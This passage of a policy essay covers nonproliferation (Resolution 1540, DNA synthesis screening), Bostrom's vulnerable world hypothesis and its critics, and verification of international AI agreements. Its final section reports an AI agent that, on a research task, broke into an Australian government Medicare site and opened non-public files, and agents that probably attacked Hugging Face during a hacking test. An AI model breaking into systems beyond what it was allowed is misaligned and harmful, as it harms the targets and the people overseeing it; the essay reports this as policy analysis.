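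Even this modest committee has trouble functioning. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. In 2025, Council members did not agree on chairs for their committees until 29 May. The experts' proposals need the committee's approval, which a single member can block. The United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. MacNaughtan complained that objections have kept the experts from attending meetings where they could advise governments.

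### What the compliance figures measure

By October 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the committee at least one report, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). A report is weak evidence of how well a country's controls work. The committee also keeps a table for each country, with a field for every law or measure the resolution requires. In its 2022 review, it put worldwide implementation at 56 percent, about 6 percent more than in 2016. The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) points out that this is just the share of fields that are filled in, so an export law that nobody enforces counts as much as a strict one.

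If the increase was six percentage points over six years, then at that rate the world would fill in the last field in about 2066.

Implementation also varies widely by region. *Towards the Next Decade* (Bosman 2024) reports that African states had implemented 38 percent of the measures in 2021, up from 30 percent in the previous review, while the mainly Western group stayed at 86 percent. Older figures in the Institute for Security Studies' *AU to keep building on progress to curb WMD* put Eastern Europe at 80 percent, Asia and the Pacific at 41, and Latin America and the Caribbean at 39.

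Closing these gaps seems to take political will as well as money and trained staff, which richer countries could supply. The committee lists 46 states and 20 organisations that offer help, but it received only five requests for assistance in the year to October 2025. The Stimson Center reported in 2024 that countries found it hard to get help this way, and the committee has since revised the procedure. Some governments also have more urgent problems than a smuggler who may never come. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a 2018 article, found that by then most countries understood what they needed to do, and put political will first among the factors that determine whether they do it.

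The figures may also make rich countries look safer than they are. Khan took his knowledge from the Netherlands and bought many of his parts in Europe. A country can fill in most of its fields and still leave a serious gap, as the United States has in its biotechnology industry.

### Who checks an order for DNA

Instead of extracting DNA from a living thing, biologists can send a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and posts it to them. This is routine in medical research. But in 2002 scientists announced they had made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and people began to worry that someone would order the genes of a dangerous pathogen. *Screening* means comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a good reason to want the DNA.

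Companies started screening gene synthesis orders before governments told them to. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

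| Place | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Federal rules for buyers with government research money, due in April 2025 and then sent back for revision; no duty on sellers as of January 2026 |
| California | A bill that would require screening within the state |
| European Union | A proposed Biotech Act, not yet law in August 2026 |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance, issued in 2024 |

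The American rules never covered sellers directly. Under a 2024 framework, researchers with federal funding would have had to buy from companies that screen, but other customers could buy from any company. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that this requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework by early August. In January 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that American companies still did not have to screen, and that in recent tests several had been willing to send fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

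A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require all American suppliers to screen. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* still described the Biotech Act as a proposal in August 2026.

A single careless supplier matters because a buyer can choose whom to ask. Suppose nine of ten suppliers screen, and each of the nine catches 95 percent of dangerous orders. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail about 86 percent of the time, but one who knew which supplier didn't screen would have every order filled. This is close to the weakest-link problem described earlier. The nine careful companies may even lose business to the tenth, since screening takes time and money. Emily Leproust, who runs the large supplier Twist Bioscience, says most companies are "good actors" but some are not. Companies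 like hers have a commercial interest in making their competitors screen too, but that doesn't make the argument for universal screening wrong.

Universal screening would not be enough if every company worked alone. If ten companies each caught 95 percent of dangerous orders and their mistakes were independent, a buyer who tried all ten would still have a 40 percent chance of getting one order through. If the first refusal brought the police, the chance would be close to 5 percent. Suppliers therefore need to keep records and report what they refuse. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls for American law to require records, partly because an order can look harmless on its own. Screening and recordkeeping are harder when customers make DNA on machines in their own laboratories, because there may be no outside supplier to refuse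 the order.

The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest, because a piece of DNA is not a weapon and the recipient would need considerable skill to do anything with it. Aum's failures with germs show how hard that was. Screening is still a cheap way to intervene, and the companies that do it can stop an order before anyone has to find a hidden laboratory.

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that Resolution 1540 and the weapons treaties already oblige states to introduce screening. This is a reasonable reading of the duty to adopt "effective" controls, but it would mean that the United States, which sponsored the resolution, has been falling short of its obligations. The 1540 Committee has no power to rule on whether a state has done so.

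### Lack of capacity and lack of will

The case for relying on national police and voluntary cooperation is quite strong. Local police officers, customs officials and regulators have to do the work, and an international agency could not replace them. The search of the *BBC China* needed only four or five governments. Governments that lack laboratories or border staff can accept help from richer ones without giving up any sovereignty, and most governments have an interest in keeping terrorists off their territory.

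Training and equipment won't make every government want to stop smugglers. Pakistan protected Khan even after his network had embarrassed it. Other governments may profit from a lightly regulated free port, or may not see why they should burden their own companies to protect people abroad.

A global institution would not necessarily get an unwilling government to control smugglers. Resolution 1540 is already binding worldwide, and such a government can satisfy the resolution's committee with a report. Inspectors could find out more, but they would need consent to enter, and they would be looking for a few people in a whole country instead of a reactor or a missile silo. To be sure of finding them, somebody would have to watch nearly everyone, and few people would accept worldwide surveillance to control smugglers.

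For DNA, a smaller group of states might get most of the benefit. They could require their own suppliers to screen orders, and block sales of synthesis machines and the chemicals those machines use to foreign companies that don't. This would affect suppliers even in countries whose governments had no interest in the problem. It would need agreement among the main producers, probably including China, and it would stop working once other countries made their own machines and chemicals.

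## A thought experiment about easily made bombs, and the danger of a world authority

Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people than it wanted to because its weapons were hard to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if such weapons were easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck more than wisdom, and he points out that nobody can uninvent a technology.

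Bostrom's main example starts with a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. Bomb material turned out to be very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that in advance. In his alternative history, Bostrom imagines that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

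Governments in that world have no good options. If they closed physics departments, they could not explain why without spreading the secret, and the banned physicists would try to guess it. Scientists abroad would discover it anyway. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and people would hide some. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments pay informers, send police to raid homes, and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more of them.

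### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15 percent would be more than 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu.

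The "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

1. States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
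3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true because of easily made bombs, then anyone left out of an agreement can cause the harm, a premise that the five-step argument for global institutions lacked.

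### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easily made nuclear bombs | Individuals or small groups | Policing of individuals everywhere, plus global governance if some states won't do it |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states | Global governance |
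| 2b | Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement at home |
| 0 | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | Well-meaning people with bad luck | Neither is a direct remedy |

A Type 1 technology can be very easy to use and fairly destructive, or fairly easy to use and extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

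Reducing the number of people who want to do this would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology. It might take one, ten, or a thousand, and each power of ten seems about equally likely. Halving the number of people lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, halving prevents the catastrophe in about 10 percent of cases, and if it covers six, in about 5 percent.

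Type 2a concerns governments with ordinary motives and bad incentives. During the Cold War, both superpowers had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have pushed both towards war. Better policing at home would not have helped and might even have made things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax and conscript their people. Bostrom proposes a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons with inspections as intrusive as necessary, and suggests that the global authority might keep some of the weapons to deter cheats. He also includes in this category a race to build superintelligent machines, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system to avoid losing its lead.

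In the global warming example, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. States would have to agree on limits and enforce them, but they would not need to watch every driver. Emissions build up slowly, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few going unpunished.

The last type involves plain error. Scientists calculated that an American nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, other scientists had correctly calculated that the first nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere. A world authority could make this kind of mistake as easily as a national laboratory could. A world authority might be useful if one government stopped to check its calculations and a less careful rival wanted to carry on, but that is partly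 a Type 2a problem.

### Watching everyone

For Type 1, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. People may take the tag off only in places with other sensors. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. The names are deliberately Orwellian. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. With 8.3 billion people, that is about $1.2 trillion a year.

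The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. One in a million is 8,300 people today. If each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99 percent of them, 83 cities would still be destroyed. If police stopped all of them in countries with 95 percent of the world's population but none elsewhere, about 415 would remain free to act. This is why Bostrom says the world could not let even a single state opt out if it faced a germ that could kill billions.

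False alarms would also be a serious problem. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, police would have to investigate 8.3 million people to find the 8,300 real plotters. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter, which here would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom argues that waiting until the danger is obvious could leave too little time, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. States could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that somebody only has to switch on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it, and argues that building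 it carefully in calm times might be safer than rushing to build it in a crisis.

Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people dull and cautious. He sees a world government as a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, the experiments that could discredit that ideology might never be allowed. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories.

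Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and leave people as free as they are now. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and America's National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know. That is a reason to study the question, but it offers little reassurance about a world authority, because Apple has competitors, has to obey courts and cannot imprison its customers.

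### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper in November 2018 with a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had heard many people warn that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but had never seen a data series showing this. He cited Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history. The deadliest weapons had become enormously more powerful, but a nuclear bomb was only about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and it needed a large support team. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

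This is good evidence against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump, which is what Bostrom worries about. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the history of explosives. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen also points out that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. If somebody could turn electricity directly into a nuclear explosion, a blast equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT would take only about $50,000 of electricity.

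Almost any precaution can look reasonable if an unknown danger is enough to justify it. Hanson borrows a warning from lawyers that "bad cases make bad law". One extreme and unlikely disaster might call for more government and another for less, and comparing the two is very hard. He also objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of governance because they are supposedly well known, when there may be new downsides just as there may be new weapons.

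Nielsen questions what Bostrom's hypothesis means. He suggests comparing it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. The truth could lie anywhere between the two. He also notes that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

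The word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis even harder to test. If the world survived a dangerous invention after modest reforms, a believer could say that those reforms were a sufficient exit from the default condition. So the hypothesis alone cannot establish whether the world needs a few more inspectors or a world police force.

The danger of a technology also depends on what else people have invented. Fire is less of a threat to a city with fire brigades and fire-resistant buildings, and fast vaccines and better masks would make a new germ less deadly. Faster progress brings defences sooner, so some optimists conclude that it is safer. They may be right about some dangers, but it also brings weapons sooner, and a defence may not arrive in time or exist at all. Bostrom would prefer to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, though he accepts that it is hard to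 tell which are which.

### The authority as the catastrophe

Some critics think that Bostrom's solution could do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. States caused the events that have come closest to his threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's in less than four years. A world authority strong enough to stop every dangerous act would also be strong enough to crush dissent, which it might see as a threat to its mission. It would want powerful weapons, and factions would fight to control it. A civil war within it could be as destructive as a war between states.

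These critics also warn against assuming that a government with the power to solve a problem will use it. Many states could tax pollution within their own borders but subsidise fuel instead, because the people who benefit from the subsidies are well organised, and such groups would lobby a world government too.

Kant raised this worry in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even with the risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from a balance among vigorously competing states, not from despotism "on the graveyard of freedom", and he proposed a federation of free states.

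Kant was objecting to an empire that had absorbed its neighbours, and not every world authority would be one. Schlegel's 1796 reply to Kant, *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism*, argued that a world republic could unite politically independent nations without fusing them into one state. Kant's belief that laws weaken with distance is also less convincing now. A government with satellites and instant communication could probably rule the planet more tightly than an 18th-century king ruled his provinces, which makes despotism more dangerous and its eventual collapse less likely.

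The economist Bryan Caplan developed a modern version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a short summary of the chapter, he asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or was so only by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war after 12 years, while the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

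He answers that such regimes have trouble with succession. Future leaders see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, and some of them lose faith in the system. A regime can cut its elite off from the world, but then it stops learning and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. There would be no freer countries to compare it with, and it could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals.

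Caplan fears world government more than surveillance. He thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the main threat to such rule comes from secret sceptics within the ruling party. Writing in 2008, he thought brain scans might one day expose them. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This estimate allows for the possibility that no world government forms. If the chance of one forming were 25 percent, the chance that it would then become a lasting tyranny would be 20 percent.

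North Korea is a problem for this theory because it has handed power from father to son twice while a much richer and freer Korea lies across the border. Rival states evidently do not always bring down a totalitarian regime, though they give some of its victims somewhere to flee. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* extends the point about fleeing to milder governments, arguing that people cannot "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere.

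Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He had also argued that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough, and concluded that a world government would come about democratically or not at all. He worried that it would turn totalitarian later, and thought the chance of that was at least modest. If he is wrong about breakthroughs, someone might still impose a world government even if countries refuse to create one.

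### Mutual restraint or a world state

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous to leave states unrestrained, but that a world state would also threaten people's security. To avoid both dangers, he proposes that states bind one another through deep arms control, so that none can rule the others or easily attack them. He calls an order based on mutual restraint a "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. His main historical model is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and the federal government was too weak to dominate them.

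That union broke down in a civil war in 1861. Deudney's plan also needs the kind of inspection that states have resisted since 1946, and it would do little against a threat from a few people in a basement. But it fits Type 2a well, because it gives nobody a monopoly on force.

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, goes much further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He expects a world state, meaning a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, within a century or two. He argues that increasingly destructive wars push states towards collective security, and that people and states keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, which they can secure only under a common authority. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. He thinks a world empire that denied its subjects this recognition would be unstable, because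 they would keep fighting to get it.

This answers Kant and Caplan directly, but it is rather optimistic. People who want recognition can lose for a very long time, especially against a government that watches them closely and has no foreign enemies. Wendt's prediction also leaves largely open whether a world state would arrive before a catastrophe.

Campbell Craig, another scholar of international relations, argues that rival states need an authority above them because, if they keep their nuclear weapons, a nuclear war will eventually happen. Even a small annual risk adds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 39 percent, and at 1 percent a year it is 63 percent. Nobody knows the true annual risk. Bostrom cites a study that put the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war below 50 percent, while scholars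 such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

By the same arithmetic, a world state with a 0.5 percent chance each year of falling under a tyrant would have a 39 percent chance of doing so within a century. It might also be harder to recover from that tyranny than from a limited nuclear war.

### How much authority the argument supports

An argument for "global governance" could support three very different bodies.

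| | Limited inspectorate | Monopoly on one technology | World government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Look and report | Own or run all the dangerous facilities | Make law on any subject |
| Who uses force | Member states | Member states, unless the body has weapons of its own | The government itself |
| What a tyrant could do with it | Spy and lie | Withhold the technology or turn it against others | Rule everyone |

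The most important difference is whether member states could still resist the body if it went wrong. They could easily ignore a corrupt inspectorate. The Atomic Development Authority of 1946 would have had no army, and governments could have seized its plants on their territory. Bostrom's global authority would have its own nuclear weapons, and if its members had given up theirs, they could do little to stop it, even if its charter limited it to a single task.

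Caplan fears that a global body with limited powers would gain more. For example, a world environmental agency with real power would end up running much of each country's economy, and might grow into a government. The European Union grew roughly this way. The IAEA, however, has existed since 1957 and still cannot get into Iran's bombed enrichment plants. Too little power has so far been a much bigger problem for weapons inspectorates than too much. But none has ever controlled a weapon that could decide a war, so their record is a poor guide to what would happen if a global body controlled one.

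For the weapons that exist today, Bostrom's argument supports little more than better inspections and arms control. Both address Type 2a dangers, and only a few states have large nuclear arsenals. A Type 1 technology would require much more, but not necessarily a world government. States could police their own people to a common standard, while international inspectors checked that they did. If a state refused, somebody would have to force it to comply, and Bostrom notes that a sufficiently dominant superpower could do this as well as a global institution could. So even his most extreme case supports worldwide enforcement more clearly than a body open to all states. The argument for such a body would have to rest on legitimacy and on the fear of what a superpower with that much control would do.

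Robert Wright, a journalist whom Caplan quotes, imagined an international inspectorate that might, on rare occasions, search somebody's freezer for anthrax. He asked which the reader would rather lose: "Sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life?" Nearly everyone would agree to a freezer search if that were the worst that could happen, but a body that can search every freezer in the world against the wishes of any government has a great deal of power, and it might use that power to do something worse.

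Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of devastation this century is 5 percent and that a new world authority would cut it to 1 percent. If devastation and lasting tyranny are equally bad, the authority is worth creating as long as it adds less than 4 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. But civilisation could probably recover from losing 15 percent of its people, whereas a world tyranny might last for many centuries. If tyranny is four times as bad, the limit falls to 1 point. If the devastation would be human extinction, which is permanent, it might be worth accepting an increase of more than 4 points.

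Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and people who argue from the risk of catastrophe tend to examine only one of them. It therefore makes sense to prefer measures that lower one risk without adding much to the other, such as inspectors who cannot command troops, or vaccines, which need no world authority. That preference would be hard to defend if somebody discovered an easy way to kill billions. States would then have to choose quickly between two serious dangers, without a reliable way to tell which was greater.

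## Artificial intelligence: what one state can see of another's systems

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it got into the Medicare site and opened files that were not public.

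The Australian government did not notice the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

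OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia could examine its own servers, but it relied on a foreign company to tell it that a breach had occurred and which system was responsible.

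A month later, the victim of another break-in knew about it before the developer did. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it a few days earlier. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills, according to its technical report on the incident. The US government could hardly have declared the agents' activity to another country before OpenAI knew about it.

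OpenAI did not intend either break-in, and it eventually reported both. A state that wants to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement on AI cannot count on such a report.

### What shows from outside

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on text and other data. They then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called *inference*. For the most advanced models, both training and inference take thousands of specialised chips, which are the easiest part of the process for outsiders to track.

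Satellites can spot data centres, chip factories and power stations under construction. They are unlikely to show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction house AI chips. Electricity use helps identify the largest AI data centres. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so 50,000 of them use 35 megawatts before cooling. A thousand use less than one megawatt, which is less than many factories use.

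Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centres may work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips matter. If smaller sites also matter, they would track the chips instead. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. Finding existing chips would be harder, because millions were already in use and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central list.

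A country that makes the chips can also attach conditions to their sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists several checks that could support export controls now and an international agreement later. Officials could compare a buyer's stated plans with its line of business, or audit how much computing power cloud companies rent to each customer. They could also measure how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server, a method that exporters do not yet use. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server to allow for the trip there and back.

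This would show roughly where a chip is, if the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from a different machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a major government.

The United States could impose such conditions without a treaty, but only on buyers who need American chips. It would learn little from these conditions about chips that a rival designs and makes itself.

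### What stays hidden

Seeing a data centre is much easier than knowing what it does. AI training, AI inference and weather forecasting all consist of basic arithmetic. Patterns in power use give some clues, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could disguise them at a modest cost.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell how capable a model is. They can test the products a company sells, but the company may keep its most capable model for internal use. Australia could have tested ChatGPT and still learned little about an internal agent with fewer safeguards. Even inspectors with full access might not know what to test for, or how to elicit all of a model's capabilities.

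The last problem is keeping track of copies. A trained model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which could hold 14 copies. Sending each copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take about 19 minutes. Satellites cannot detect this copying, and once the weights have left a data centre, counting its chips will not reveal where they went.

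### Six ways to look inside

Baker and colleagues ask how a state could check rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The developer would first declare its chips and what it had used them for. The verifier would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. The models, data and code in it obey the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
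4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching each of the other three kinds of violation but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible state will build the hidden data centre and face a 30 percent chance of detection. Iraq similarly hid its nuclear weapons work from inspectors before 1991.

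Baker and colleagues propose six *layers* of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four points. They describe each layer's readiness only in words, so the times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates for the closest methods.

| Layer | Does it need the inspected state's consent? | How ready it is | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Yes | Early versions exist, probably too weak | At least 2 years |
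| Taps on the connections between chips | Yes | Needs research and new hardware | 2 to 5 years |
| Power meters and other sensors, with sample re-runs | Yes | Needs research | 1 to 5 years for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes, to work well | Nearly ready | Strong precedents |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | Nearly ready | Strong precedents |
| National intelligence | No | In use | Under 1 year for satellite images |

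A chip with the right security features would start only with approved software, then keep a signed record of what it had run. A test could also take place inside the chip, so that the verifier learned only whether a model had passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. But hardware security has a poor record, and researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. The United States and China would also have little reason to trust each other's chips to report on their domestic owners. If existing chips proved not secure enough, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

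Taps avoid this problem by using a separate device to record what passes between chips. The device could keep only samples, because at 100 gigabytes a second the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The strongest versions would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced parts of a data centre. One proposal puts a second processor beside the AI chip, in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden anything in the box, a problem that American and Russian experts also faced with their machine for checking warheads.

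*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for reducing the need for processors that both sides trust. The method gives inspectors raw evidence of what a declared group of chips has been doing, but does not help them find undeclared chips.

A verifier could use sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, subtract the work that the developer has declared, and ask about the rest. To check the declarations, it would re-run samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Suppose a developer's record of a training run has 1,000 segments and 20 of them are false. Re-running 100 segments at random would have about an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one false segment, using a tenth of the computing power needed to re-run them all.

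The subtraction is less precise because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10 trillion trillion operations may use 15 trillion trillion. A verifier has to decide whether the extra operations were ordinary repetition or a second, secret project. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements in which fairly large errors do not matter.

The other three layers depend on people, and large AI projects involve hundreds of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. For a secret project with 20 trusted staff, the chance would be 18 percent. As AI systems take over more of the programming, developers may need fewer people, which would make this kind of checking less effective.

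Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, with visits of equal length so that nobody stands out. Potential whistleblowers could then speak without their employer knowing. Interviews could also catch people who had not planned to reveal anything, if their stories were inconsistent. Neither arrangement works properly unless the inspected government lets its citizens talk to foreigners in private, which a secretive state would find hard to accept.

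National intelligence is the only layer of verification that does not need cooperation, and it can work, as it did when defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. But most countries have no spies inside Chinese or American laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This would work as long as each rival published what it found and the two did not agree to overlook each other's violations.

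Three of the six layers of verification (whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying) depend on people and can fail together. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all three one time in eight. In practice escape could be more likely, because a small, loyal and closely watched team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would make spying harder too. The technical layers could provide a more independent check, but they still need years of work.

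The layers might not have warned Australia either. They are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but one agent breaking into a website uses very little computing power. Requiring developers to report such incidents within days would have been more useful, though OpenAI would still have had to notice the break-in first.

### Letting people in sooner

Scher and Thiergart focus more than Baker and colleagues on what governments could do at short notice. They think most of the methods they describe need years of research, but that states could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that cannot trust the data a chip reports can send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras.

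Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set up a register of chips and start counting them within a year. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. A check of 300 random serial numbers would find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. If only 100 chips were missing, the chance would be 26 percent. The check would not detect chips that were never registered, which is why Scher and Thiergart want to start at the factory.

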